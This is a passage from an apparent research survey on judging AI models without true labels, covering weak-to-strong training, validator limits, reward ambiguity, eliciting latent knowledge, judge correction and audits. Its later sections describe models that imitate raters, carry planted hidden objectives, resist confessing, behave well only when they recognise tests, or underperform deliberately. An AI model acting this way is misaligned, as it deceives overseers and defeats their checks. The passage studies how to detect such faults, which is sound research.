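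Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems. The summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its PGR on the original task as 0.78. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is, combines the label with the strong model's own judgement, and trains on the result. The best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, within the noise. The researchers suspect that they asked the model for its judgement in too simple a way, so the trial doesn't show that the method can't work at that scale.

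One method with a PGR of 0.93 on the chat task includes an unsupervised probe and decides which of the probe's answers means "true" without the correct labels. It picks the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels. A user could do the same, provided the supervisor is right more often than not.

### Predicting success from the models alone

Some researchers have looked for ways to tell, without true labels, whether weak-to-strong training has worked. Charikar and colleagues found in 2024 that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives an example that helps explain why.

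Let the true answer $y$ be a number with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor sees only a noisy version of it, $q = \sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise with variance 1. Its best prediction is

$$\sqrt{\eta}\,q = \eta\,y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\;\zeta$$

which has an average squared error of $1-\eta$. The student's main feature is $y$ itself, so when it trains on these predictions, it learns the part that $y$ can explain, $\eta y$. The noise averages out. Its squared error is $(1-\eta)^2$.

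If $\eta$ is 0.6, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16. The improvement of 0.24 equals the average squared difference between their predictions, which a user could measure. The user has to measure it on new examples, because the student may have memorised the supervisor's answers to the training examples without losing accuracy elsewhere.

The same measurement is misleading if the student's main feature is the wrong one. Suppose $\zeta$ is a statement's political leaning, which influences the supervisor's judgement, and the student learns $\sqrt{0.24}\,\zeta$ instead of truth. Its squared error is 1.24, three times the supervisor's. The average squared difference between the student and the supervisor is now 0.36, so by this measure the student looks even better than before.

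Xue and colleagues propose a measure based on the internal features of both models. Let $P_w$ be a matrix that keeps the part of a set of labels that the supervisor can express with its main features, and let $P_s$ do the same for the student. If $\hat y$ contains the true labels of $n$ examples, they prove that under certain conditions the average squared difference between the student and the ceiling is close to

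$$\Big\lVert P_s\,(I-P_w)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\hat y\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $(I-P_w)\hat y$ is the part of the truth that the supervisor misses, and $P_s$ keeps the mistakes the student can learn. The formula needs the true labels, so Xue and colleagues replace it with a worst case over all possible labels, which depends only on $P_s(I-P_w)$. With $\eta$ at 0.6, this gives an upper bound of 0.40, while the actual value is 0.16. The bound equals the supervisor's own error, so it doesn't show that the student has improved. Their tighter version of the bound is exact in this example.

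The experiments kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor, using 150 small models to predict molecular properties, and 22 embedding models and 28 language models for text. The measure was strongly correlated with the student's error, so it could help a user choose between supervisors. But it can't help them decide which checkpoint to keep, because it uses features that the models had before the student's training.

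### Reward models on a new dataset

Even a sound stopping rule may work only on data similar to the data used to set it. Le and colleagues tested weakly supervised reward models on datasets absent from training and measured how far they fell short of a strong model trained on true labels from the new dataset. With plain weak-to-strong training, the average shortfall was 6.37 points. Training on true labels from the original dataset would still have left a shortfall of 5.22 points, so most of the shortfall came from the change of dataset and only 1.15 points came from the weak labels.

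Choosing a better point to stop training on the original dataset still helped on the new ones. In one experiment, Le and colleagues trained Llama students on HelpSteer3, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. They compared the last checkpoint with one chosen using HelpSteer3 validation data, and with their own method, which limits how far the student's internal features move during training. The table shows how many points each student gained over its supervisor.

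| | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Limited feature change | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Le and colleagues chose the strength of this limit by validation on HelpSteer3 and then kept it fixed for every other dataset and model. The results elsewhere are therefore a fairer test than if they had retuned it each time. Across all their experiments, the method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons.

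PGR was of little use for judging these models. On one dataset, the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor, so a student that beat the supervisor by 0.82 points had a PGR of about 1,000%. Another student had a PGR of 1,538% on the same dataset but was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor on a different one.

Checking accuracy on the original dataset can be misleading too. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with limited feature change was 0.33 points more accurate than its supervisor on that dataset but 2.61 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful.

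## Which errors can no check without true labels detect?

No validator can catch an error if the available data would look exactly the same had the answers been right. Other errors can get past a particular validator, though a better one might catch them. For example, reverse validation can give a perfect score to a model that mistakes every healthy scan for a diseased one, and held-out weak labels can favour a student model that has learned its supervisor's mistakes.

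### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose models A and B answer yes-or-no questions and disagree on a share $q$ of them. A is right on all the disputed questions in world 1, and B is right on all of them in world 2. Everything the user can observe is the same in both worlds, including the questions, the models' answers, any weak labels, and any true labels for other data.

A validator computes its choice from these observations, so it makes the same choice in both worlds. Picking A gives a selection loss of zero in world 1 and $q$ in world 2, and picking B gives the reverse. Every validator that follows a fixed rule therefore has a selection loss of $q$ in one of the worlds.

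Choosing by coin toss has an expected loss of only $q/2$ in each world. More generally, a validator that picks A with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $(1-p)q$ in world 1 and $pq$ in world 2, and the larger of these is at least $q/2$. Adding more unlabelled questions wouldn't change this, because they would also look the same in both worlds.

The two worlds in the proof need not be equally plausible. A user may have good reason to believe in one of them, and every validator relies on some such reason. For example, the entropy validator assumes that the more confident model is right. Assuming covariate shift can also give a reason to choose one world, provided the labelled source data include questions like the disputed ones.

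Users can also bound the selection loss without labels, because they can measure $q$ by counting disagreements. The accuracies of two models can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If the chosen model disagrees with each other candidate on at most 2% of the target examples, the selection loss is at most two percentage points. This bound doesn't show that the chosen model is accurate, since all the candidates may be wrong where they agree.

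Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine its accuracy on the target only if they also determine the target's labelling rule, which would be enough to build the best possible classifier.

They also show that two common assumptions can give different accuracies for the same unlabelled data. In a simplified version of their example, half of a hospital's old patients have a disease. A spot appears on the scans of 90% of the diseased patients and 30% of the healthy ones, and a model diagnoses disease whenever it sees a spot. At a new hospital, 78% of scans have a spot, up from 60%, and the unlabelled scans fit both assumptions. Under covariate shift, patients with the same scan result are as likely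 to have the disease as before, and the model is right 78% of the time. Under label shift, the disease is more common, but spots appear at the same rates as before among diseased and healthy patients. This means 80% of the new patients are diseased and the model is right 86% of the time.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives another example, in which a classifier must use either a point's horizontal position or its vertical position, and no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can show which. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies methods that output a set of possible labels and guarantee that the set usually includes the right one. To keep that guarantee under every labelling that fits the data, the sets must include labels that are wrong under the actual labelling.

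Real shifts are often less severe than the worst case. Garg and colleagues' own estimator uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold. If a model is right on 85% of source examples, they choose the threshold that 85% of all source examples exceed. They then estimate target accuracy as the share of target examples above that threshold. Across image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They point out that the estimator must still fail on some kinds of shift.

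### Ambiguity that does no harm

Potential shaping, the bonus built from a function $\Phi$ of the state that EPIC ignores, is the standard example of a harmless difference between a learned reward and the true one. Over $n$ steps, the intermediate terms of the bonus cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the discount $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the run continues, so every policy's total from a given starting state changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They also proved that any other change, except multiplying the reward by a positive number, can alter the best policy in some environment.

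Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a harmful bonus of this other kind. A robot footballer earns extra reward for touching the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score. With a potential-based bonus, the robot would lose as much by moving away from the ball as it gained by reaching it, so vibrating would earn nothing.

### Which ambiguities matter for which uses

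*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the evidence lead to the same result.

| Evidence | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
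|---|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Demonstrations in which costlier mistakes are rarer, by a known formula | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula | Rewards for impossible events | Yes |
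| The same comparisons without errors | In some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |

A rater who makes predictable errors provides more information about rewards than one who never errs. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a robot can either take the middle outcome for certain or gamble on an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is better because it is worth 1.5 on average. An error-free rater always ranks the outcomes correctly, but that ranking also fits rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. Under those rewards, the gamble is worth only 0.75, and the robot would wrongly avoid it. A rater who errs more often on close comparisons also shows how far apart the outcomes are.

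Using the learned reward in a new environment is riskier. Suppose pushing a block lands it in the bin half the time and on the floor otherwise. The true reward is 1 for the bin and 0 for the floor, but the learned reward reverses these values. Both give an average of 0.5 for pushing, so they lead to the same policy. If someone installs a guide rail that sends every block into the bin, pushing is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the learned one.

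Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem affects both kinds of demonstrations in the table. If the probabilities of an action's possible outcomes change in a new environment, the action's learned reward there could be almost anything. The result requires a reward that can vary with the outcome. A reward based only on the state and action would not be ambiguous in this way, although it could still be ambiguous in others.

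### When the demonstrator makes systematic mistakes

The table assumes that the learner knows how people's errors arise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner. The planner is a rule that turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases. If the planner can be any rule, any reward can fit any behaviour.

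For example, someone at a vending machine always takes crisps instead of an apple. At least four pairs of planner and reward explain this:

| Planner | Reward for crisps | Reward for apple | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes crisps whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Crisps |
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Crisps |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Crisps |
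| Gives in to salty food | 0 | 1 | Crisps |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate, because anyone can construct them mechanically from any behaviour. All four pairs would score 100% on held-out choices. But an assistant that shopped for this person would buy crisps under the second pair, apples under the third and fourth, and either under the first. Watching the person in more situations wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

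Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because each needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Reversing both the planner and the reward, which turns the second pair into the third, also adds almost no code.

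A realistic pair probably needs a longer program, because it would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This step is an argument, not a proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but only if they already knew the right pair.

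The usual reply is that we don't need to consider every possible planner. Under the Boltzmann model of human error (the second kind of evidence in the earlier table), any ambiguity left in the reward is harmless for planning in the same environment. If someone takes crisps over an apple 88% of the time, the simplest version of the model implies that crisps are worth 2 more to them than the apple. Assuming this model rules out the degenerate planners, but it also rules out temptation, which may be the real reason they take the crisps.

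A weaker assumption might do better. Suppose the learner assumes that people choose more wisely a day ahead than when they are hungry. If this person orders an apple for tomorrow but takes crisps at the machine, the learner concludes that they would rather eat the apple. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set, with enough data, will be sufficient. But data on behaviour alone can't show whether the assumptions are right.

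Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls a bet. She may want the money and infer from the cards that Bob's hand is weak, or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that his hand is strong. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, a reader who knew what its variables stood for could tell from the code whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour.

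### A truthful reporter and one that imitates its raters

Models that answer questions raise the same problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases they can judge from the video.

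This training could produce either of two reporters. A truthful reporter translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. A rater-simulating reporter gives the answer that a person would believe after watching the video. The two reporters give the same answers whenever the raters are right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the truthful reporter's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the other's is that it is safe.

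A truthful reporter can't outscore one that simulates the raters when both are tested on held-out labels from those same raters. If the raters are right on all 1,000 held-out questions, both score 100%. If the raters are wrong on 30, the truthful reporter scores 97% and the simulator still scores 100%.

*Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on who supplied the labels. Models that assigned detailed subject labels to scientific records had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false labels) of about 0.54 when tested against labels from routine indexing, but only about 0.03 against independently verified labels. The models still ranked possible labels with some success, so they had learned something about the subjects.

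A user can't simply choose the reporter that disagrees with the raters. Suppose that in 3% of cases one reporter reports that the diamond is gone, while the raters and a second reporter report that it is there. Either the first reporter has detected thefts that the others can't, or its reports of theft are false. These are the two worlds of the earlier proof, with $q$ equal to 3%.

Unlike the validators in that proof, researchers may be able to examine the reporter's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a contest that drew 197 proposals for training a truthful reporter. One proposal rewarded reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera, as a truthful reporter's would. But a reporter could also do this by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video. Another rewarded answers that help a second AI system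 with some task, but a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. These counterexamples show that the methods could fail, but not how often they would.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method using only feedback on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct during training. In the paper's example, a model answers questions about the weather, and its developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. Their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone, so the model may learn to give answers that its evaluators would accept instead of its own best guesses.

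The theorem rules out certainty that a model is honest, but an honest model may still be likely. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones truthfully, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. A check that uses only the raters' answers can't show whether the reporter answers the hard questions truthfully.

### Bounds in place of a single number

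When the data fit several possible accuracies, a user can report the range, which statisticians call partial identification. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to classifiers trained on weak labels. The user measures how the classifier's answers relate to the weak labels and estimates how the weak labels relate to the truth. Together, these two relationships limit the classifier's accuracy to a range but don't determine its exact value.

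Suppose a weak labeller is right on a share $r$ of yes-or-no questions, and a classifier agrees with it on a share $a$. If these shares are the same for both weak labels, "yes" and "no", then

$$|r+a-1| \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1-|r-a|$$

If the labeller's accuracy $r$ is 80% and the classifier agrees with the labeller on a share $a$ of 90% of cases, the classifier's accuracy is between 70% and 90%. It is 90% if every disagreement corrects one of the labeller's mistakes, and 70% if every disagreement is a new mistake. If the disagreements were unrelated to the labeller's mistakes, the accuracy would be 74%, but they probably are related if the classifier has learned anything about the truth.

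Better information about the weak labels narrows the range of possible accuracies. Suppose the user learns that the labeller is always right on an identifiable 60% of the questions and right half the time on the rest. If the classifier agrees with the labeller on 90% of each group, its accuracy is between 70% and 78%. If the weak labels determined the true answers exactly, the range would shrink to a single number.

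Maia Polo and colleagues calculate such bounds for more complicated cases, including tasks with many categories and several weak labellers. To estimate how weak labels relate to the truth, they mainly used Snorkel, a tool that doesn't need a true label for each example. On a set of news articles in four categories, the bounds put the classifier's accuracy between 42% and 90%, and its accuracy on test labels was 76%. On a text task with nine categories, the bounds were 36% and 70%, and the test accuracy was 56%. Ranges this wide would rarely be enough to certify a model, but the ranges were narrow on some other datasets.

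The bounds can also help choose between models. On two video datasets with narrow ranges, picking the model whose range had the highest midpoint gave F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.76, compared with 0.91 and 0.71 when picking by 100 true labels. On three text datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other. The same calculation could bound the difference between two models. If that range included zero, the data would not be enough to tell which model was better.

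These ranges still depend on assumptions. Maia Polo and colleagues gave Snorkel the true frequency of each category, calculated from the training labels, but a user without those labels would have to estimate it. The labeller's reliability matters even more. In the simple example, if the labeller is right only 60% of the time instead of 80%, the accuracy is between 50% and 70%, which overlaps the original range of 70% to 90% only at 70%. Comparing weak labellers with each other won't reveal this lower reliability if they make the same mistakes, so checking it requires at least a few trusted labels.

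## How much do a few trusted labels, or tasks with known answers, add?

A single trusted label can sometimes settle a choice between two models that no amount of unlabelled data could settle. If one model is right on every question they disagree about, checking one of those questions shows which model it is. More often each model is right on some of them, and the user needs enough labels to tell which is right on more.

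### How many labels a comparison takes

If a model's accuracy is $p$, an estimate of it from $n$ random labelled examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 16 points wide.

Comparing two models takes far more. Suppose both are about 80% accurate, their true accuracies are 2 points apart, and the user tests each on its own examples. A measured difference of 2 points reaches the usual 95% threshold when

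$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}100$$

labels for each model. Even then, the test would miss the real difference about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 6,300 labels each.

Testing both models on the same examples requires far fewer labels. When the models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 6% of yes-or-no questions, with one model right on 4% of all questions and the other right on the remaining 2%. About 570 questions are then enough to reach the threshold, and the user needs trusted labels only for the 34 or so where the models disagree. Those labels would show which model is better, but not how accurate either one is.

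A user who only wants a good model can also tolerate mistakes in ranking models that are nearly equally good. The table applies the earlier formula for selection loss to 25 candidates that average about 80% accuracy. The validator is accuracy on a small trusted set. Its correlation with true accuracy is $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and $s$ is the standard error of the test.

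| Trusted labels | Standard error | Expected loss if σ = 2 | Expected loss if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

When the candidates are widely spread, 100 labels remove more than three quarters of the loss. This fits Salvador and colleagues' finding that choosing models with 100 target labels worked almost as well as using all the target labels. The losses would be somewhat smaller in practice, because testing every candidate on the same examples cancels part of the error.

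### Validation sets that users would not have

Researchers who study learning from few labels have often used many more labels for validation than for training. Semi-supervised learning trains on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one, and researchers usually simulate it by discarding most of the labels in an existing dataset. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* that many papers using SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, kept 1,000 labels for training and about 7,000 for validation. In practice, someone with 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

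To show what a smaller validation set could do, they used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true value. By this inequality, being 95% sure that a measured error rate is within one percentage point of the truth takes nearly 20,000 labels. That number is cautious because the inequality holds for any error rate. For a model that is wrong 5.5% of the time, the standard-error formula gives about 2,000 labels, which is still twice the number of training labels.

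They then measured the problem directly by testing trained models on ten separate validation sets of each size. The five semi-supervised methods had error rates between 5.35% and 7.62% on the full test set. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation labels, but none with 100, a more realistic number for someone with 1,000 training labels, even when they compared the methods on the same examples.

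Oliver and colleagues also tuned the supervised baseline as much as the semi-supervised methods, with 1,000 trials each. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the baseline's error was 20.26%, compared with 34.85% in an earlier paper. The Π-Model, a semi-supervised method, improved on the baseline by 3.9 percentage points, down from 22.5 in the earlier paper. The two studies used different networks, so tuning explains only part of the change. A network trained first on ImageNet, another labelled dataset, and then on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels did better than any of the semi-supervised methods.

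Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons still relied on the large validation sets for tuning. They warn that a method that needs heavy tuning for each task will be of little use to people with validation sets of realistic size.

### Should the trusted labels go into training instead?

Trusted labels can be used for validation, but training on them might help more. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weaker Than You Think*, using eight English datasets for tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text. The weak labels came from simple rules, such as keyword matches. The researchers trained the same language model, RoBERTa-base, with five methods for learning from weak labels, and compared three ways of choosing settings.

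All five methods beat the weak labels they had learned from when validated on clean labels, but barely did so when validated on weak labels. Settings chosen using weak labels were no better than settings drawn at random, so the methods depended on clean labels even though they appeared not to need them.

The performance of weak-supervision methods usually levelled off at about 30 clean examples per category, or 200 sentences for the name-finding tasks. But Zhu and colleagues found that training directly on the clean examples usually worked better. They compared it with COSINE, one of the strongest weak-supervision methods, which used the same examples only for validation. COSINE did better with fewer than five examples per category. With ten, direct training was ahead on three of the four text-classification datasets, and it caught up at 10 to 20 on the two datasets about relations between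 words. It needed 50 sentences to catch up on one name-finding dataset and 400 on the other, which is about 0.3% of the weakly labelled sentences that COSINE trained on.

Direct training used one fixed set of hyperparameters, drawn at random from published ranges, and always kept the last checkpoint, so it needed no validation labels. This makes the comparison fair to COSINE.

Zhu and colleagues trained a model on the weak labels in the ordinary way, then continued training it on the clean ones. This simple approach matched or beat more sophisticated methods that were also followed by training on the clean labels. With 50 clean examples per category, however, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

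Performance was best when around half of the clean labels agreed with the weak labels, and fell substantially when more than 70% did. A user could therefore look for examples where the weak labels are probably wrong. But accuracy measured on such a sample would not represent accuracy on the whole task unless the user corrected for how the examples were chosen, for instance with importance weights.

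Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets suited a strong pretrained English model, which can learn from very few examples, and that their weak labels came mostly from simple rules. They add that someone who knows how noisy the weak labels are might also choose good settings without clean labels. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a later benchmark paper, argues that such tasks are too easy. Its tasks have more categories, less balanced data and a greater need for expert knowledge, and its labelling rules are more carefully written. In many of these cases, supervised training needed over 1,000 labelled examples to match weak supervision.

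The two results are compatible because the break-even point depends on how hard the task is and how good the weak labels are. A user with a new task can find that point by trying both approaches, which is why Zhu and colleagues ask researchers to report how many clean labels it would take to match a proposed method's performance.

Training on every trusted label leaves none to measure the result, so a user who must certify a model has to hold some back. Some trusted evidence, such as twenty verdicts on finished robots, may also be awkward to train on. And if a label set is meant to catch a model that tells raters what they want to hear, training on it may teach the model to pass that particular check.

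### Correcting a cheap judge

Labels held back for measurement can give a more precise estimate when combined with a language model's grades. The model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, which makes its average grade very precise but not necessarily accurate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct that average with a few trusted labels. The user averages the model's grades over the large set, measures the model's mean error on the small labelled set, and subtracts that error from the average.

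Suppose a judge marks 82% of 10,000 answers as correct. Experts and the judge then both grade another 200 answers drawn at random from the same source. The judge passed 24 wrong answers and failed 6 right ones, so it overstated accuracy by 18 answers in 200, or 9 percentage points. Subtracting this from 82% gives a corrected estimate of 73%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 82% | 81.2% to 82.8% |
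| Trusted labels alone, 200 answers | 73% | 66.8% to 79.2% |
| Judge corrected by trusted labels | 73% | 67.7% to 78.3% |

The row for trusted labels alone assumes that experts found 73% of the 200 answers correct. Almost all the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from estimating the judge's error rate on those 200 answers. The 9-point correction has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 0.4 for the judge's average. Having the judge grade another million answers would therefore barely narrow the interval.

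The method makes no assumptions about the judge. A biased judge still gives a valid interval, and a more accurate one gives a narrower interval. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the version with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the judge. If $g$ is the judge's grade, $z$ the trusted one, $U$ the number of answers in the large set and $L$ the number in the small one, the estimate is

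$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(z_i - \lambda g_i\big)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ subtracts the full error, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. Any fixed value gives an estimate that is right on average, and a well-chosen one is never noisier than the estimate from the trusted labels alone. The best value here is about 0.67, which narrows the margin from 5.3 points to 5.0. The formula closely resembles the doubly robust estimator, with the judge in place of the fitted values.

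If the judge's grades have a correlation of $\rho$ with the trusted ones, the judge can make $L$ trusted labels worth at most $L/(1-\rho^2)$. The correlation in the example is 0.59, so the 200 labels are worth at most 309. At a correlation of 0.9, they could be worth up to about 1,050.

The interval also doesn't establish that the model meets a 70% standard, because its lower end is 67.7%. If the estimate stayed at 73%, establishing this would take about 650 trusted labels.

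The correction applies only to the kind of answers the experts checked. After further training, the policy may produce answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses, and the 9-point correction would then be too small. A random sample of 200 answers would usually miss a failure as rare as the invented citations in the earlier example. Mistakes in the trusted labels also cause errors in the estimate.

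### Hiding answers that experts know

Nobody can supply trusted labels for questions that no available expert can answer. Researchers can instead test a supervision method on questions that experts can answer, while hiding those answers from the supervisors. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of its non-expert supervisors and that of the experts who judge the outcome.

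Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering difficult exam questions and timed questions about long passages. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without its help. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell useful advice from persuasive mistakes. The weak-to-strong experiments use the same idea, with a small model in place of the non-expert participants.

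A sandwiching test shows that a method can work on questions some person can answer, but the method is needed for questions that no expert can answer, where the model may make different mistakes. The model in the test may also have no incentive to mislead its supervisors, so success with an unreliable model is weak evidence that the method would work with a deceptive one.

The number of stand-in tasks usually matters more than the number of labels in each. Suppose a validator's selection loss averages 3 points over nine tasks, with a standard deviation of 4 points between tasks. The standard error of the average is 1.3 points, but the loss on a tenth task of the same kind could easily be 7. Labelling more examples in the original nine tasks wouldn't narrow the range of likely losses on the tenth. Large differences between tasks are realistic, since the validators for image classifiers worked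 well on some tasks and chose nearly useless models on others.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

Researchers can also create the error they want a check to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models favour, even when users wouldn't want it. They trained it on invented documents describing these supposed preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. They then rewarded it for acting on some of the preferences, and it also acted on others that it had only read about.

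Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, although four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate.

The training data also contained documents describing the preferences that the model had learned to exploit, so an auditor who searched the data well could find a direct explanation of the planted objective. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might not contain such documents.

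*AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and used an AI agent as the auditor. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made auditing harder. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. A detection rate measured on one set of planted faults may therefore not apply even to the same faults planted another way.

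Auditors in these exercises also know that there is something to find. In a real audit there may be nothing, so the auditor needs to know how often the method raises false alarms. Measuring that requires testing the method on models without a planted fault.

### Would the check have found the opposite?

Passing a check is informative only if a model with a problem would probably have failed it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden fault, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance of a fault falls only to 6.3% if the audit misses 60% of such faults, but to 0.6% if it misses 5%.

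Researchers can estimate how often auditors miss faults by planting some. If auditors catch 16 of 20 planted faults, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 44%. Across that interval, a clean audit would lower the 10% chance of a fault to between 0.7% and 4.7%. This calculation assumes that real faults are no harder to find than planted ones, which *AuditBench* gives reason to doubt.

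The same question arose over Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on whether its models pursue harmful aims of their own. Anthropic argues that severe and pervasive misalignment of this kind is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based partly on an alignment assessment of the models and partly on experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass, just as the reporter that imitates its raters does.

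METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

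Their conclusion about the level of risk can therefore hold even if there are strong doubts about the method. But it will stop holding sooner than a conclusion based on a successful check would, because models become more capable. Capability is also hard to verify, since a model could deliberately do badly on a test.

In March 2026, METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect problems, because the model might have recognised the tests. METR was more confident in the low risk estimate because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence against frequent faults, but much weaker evidence against a fault that appears only in rare, high-stakes situations.

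Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can judge whether the conclusions follow. She also points out that good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that the models learned in training to do well on those benchmarks.

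Developers use several checks, partly because each misses different faults. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and the shortcomings of each. Combining checks helps little if they all miss the same faults.

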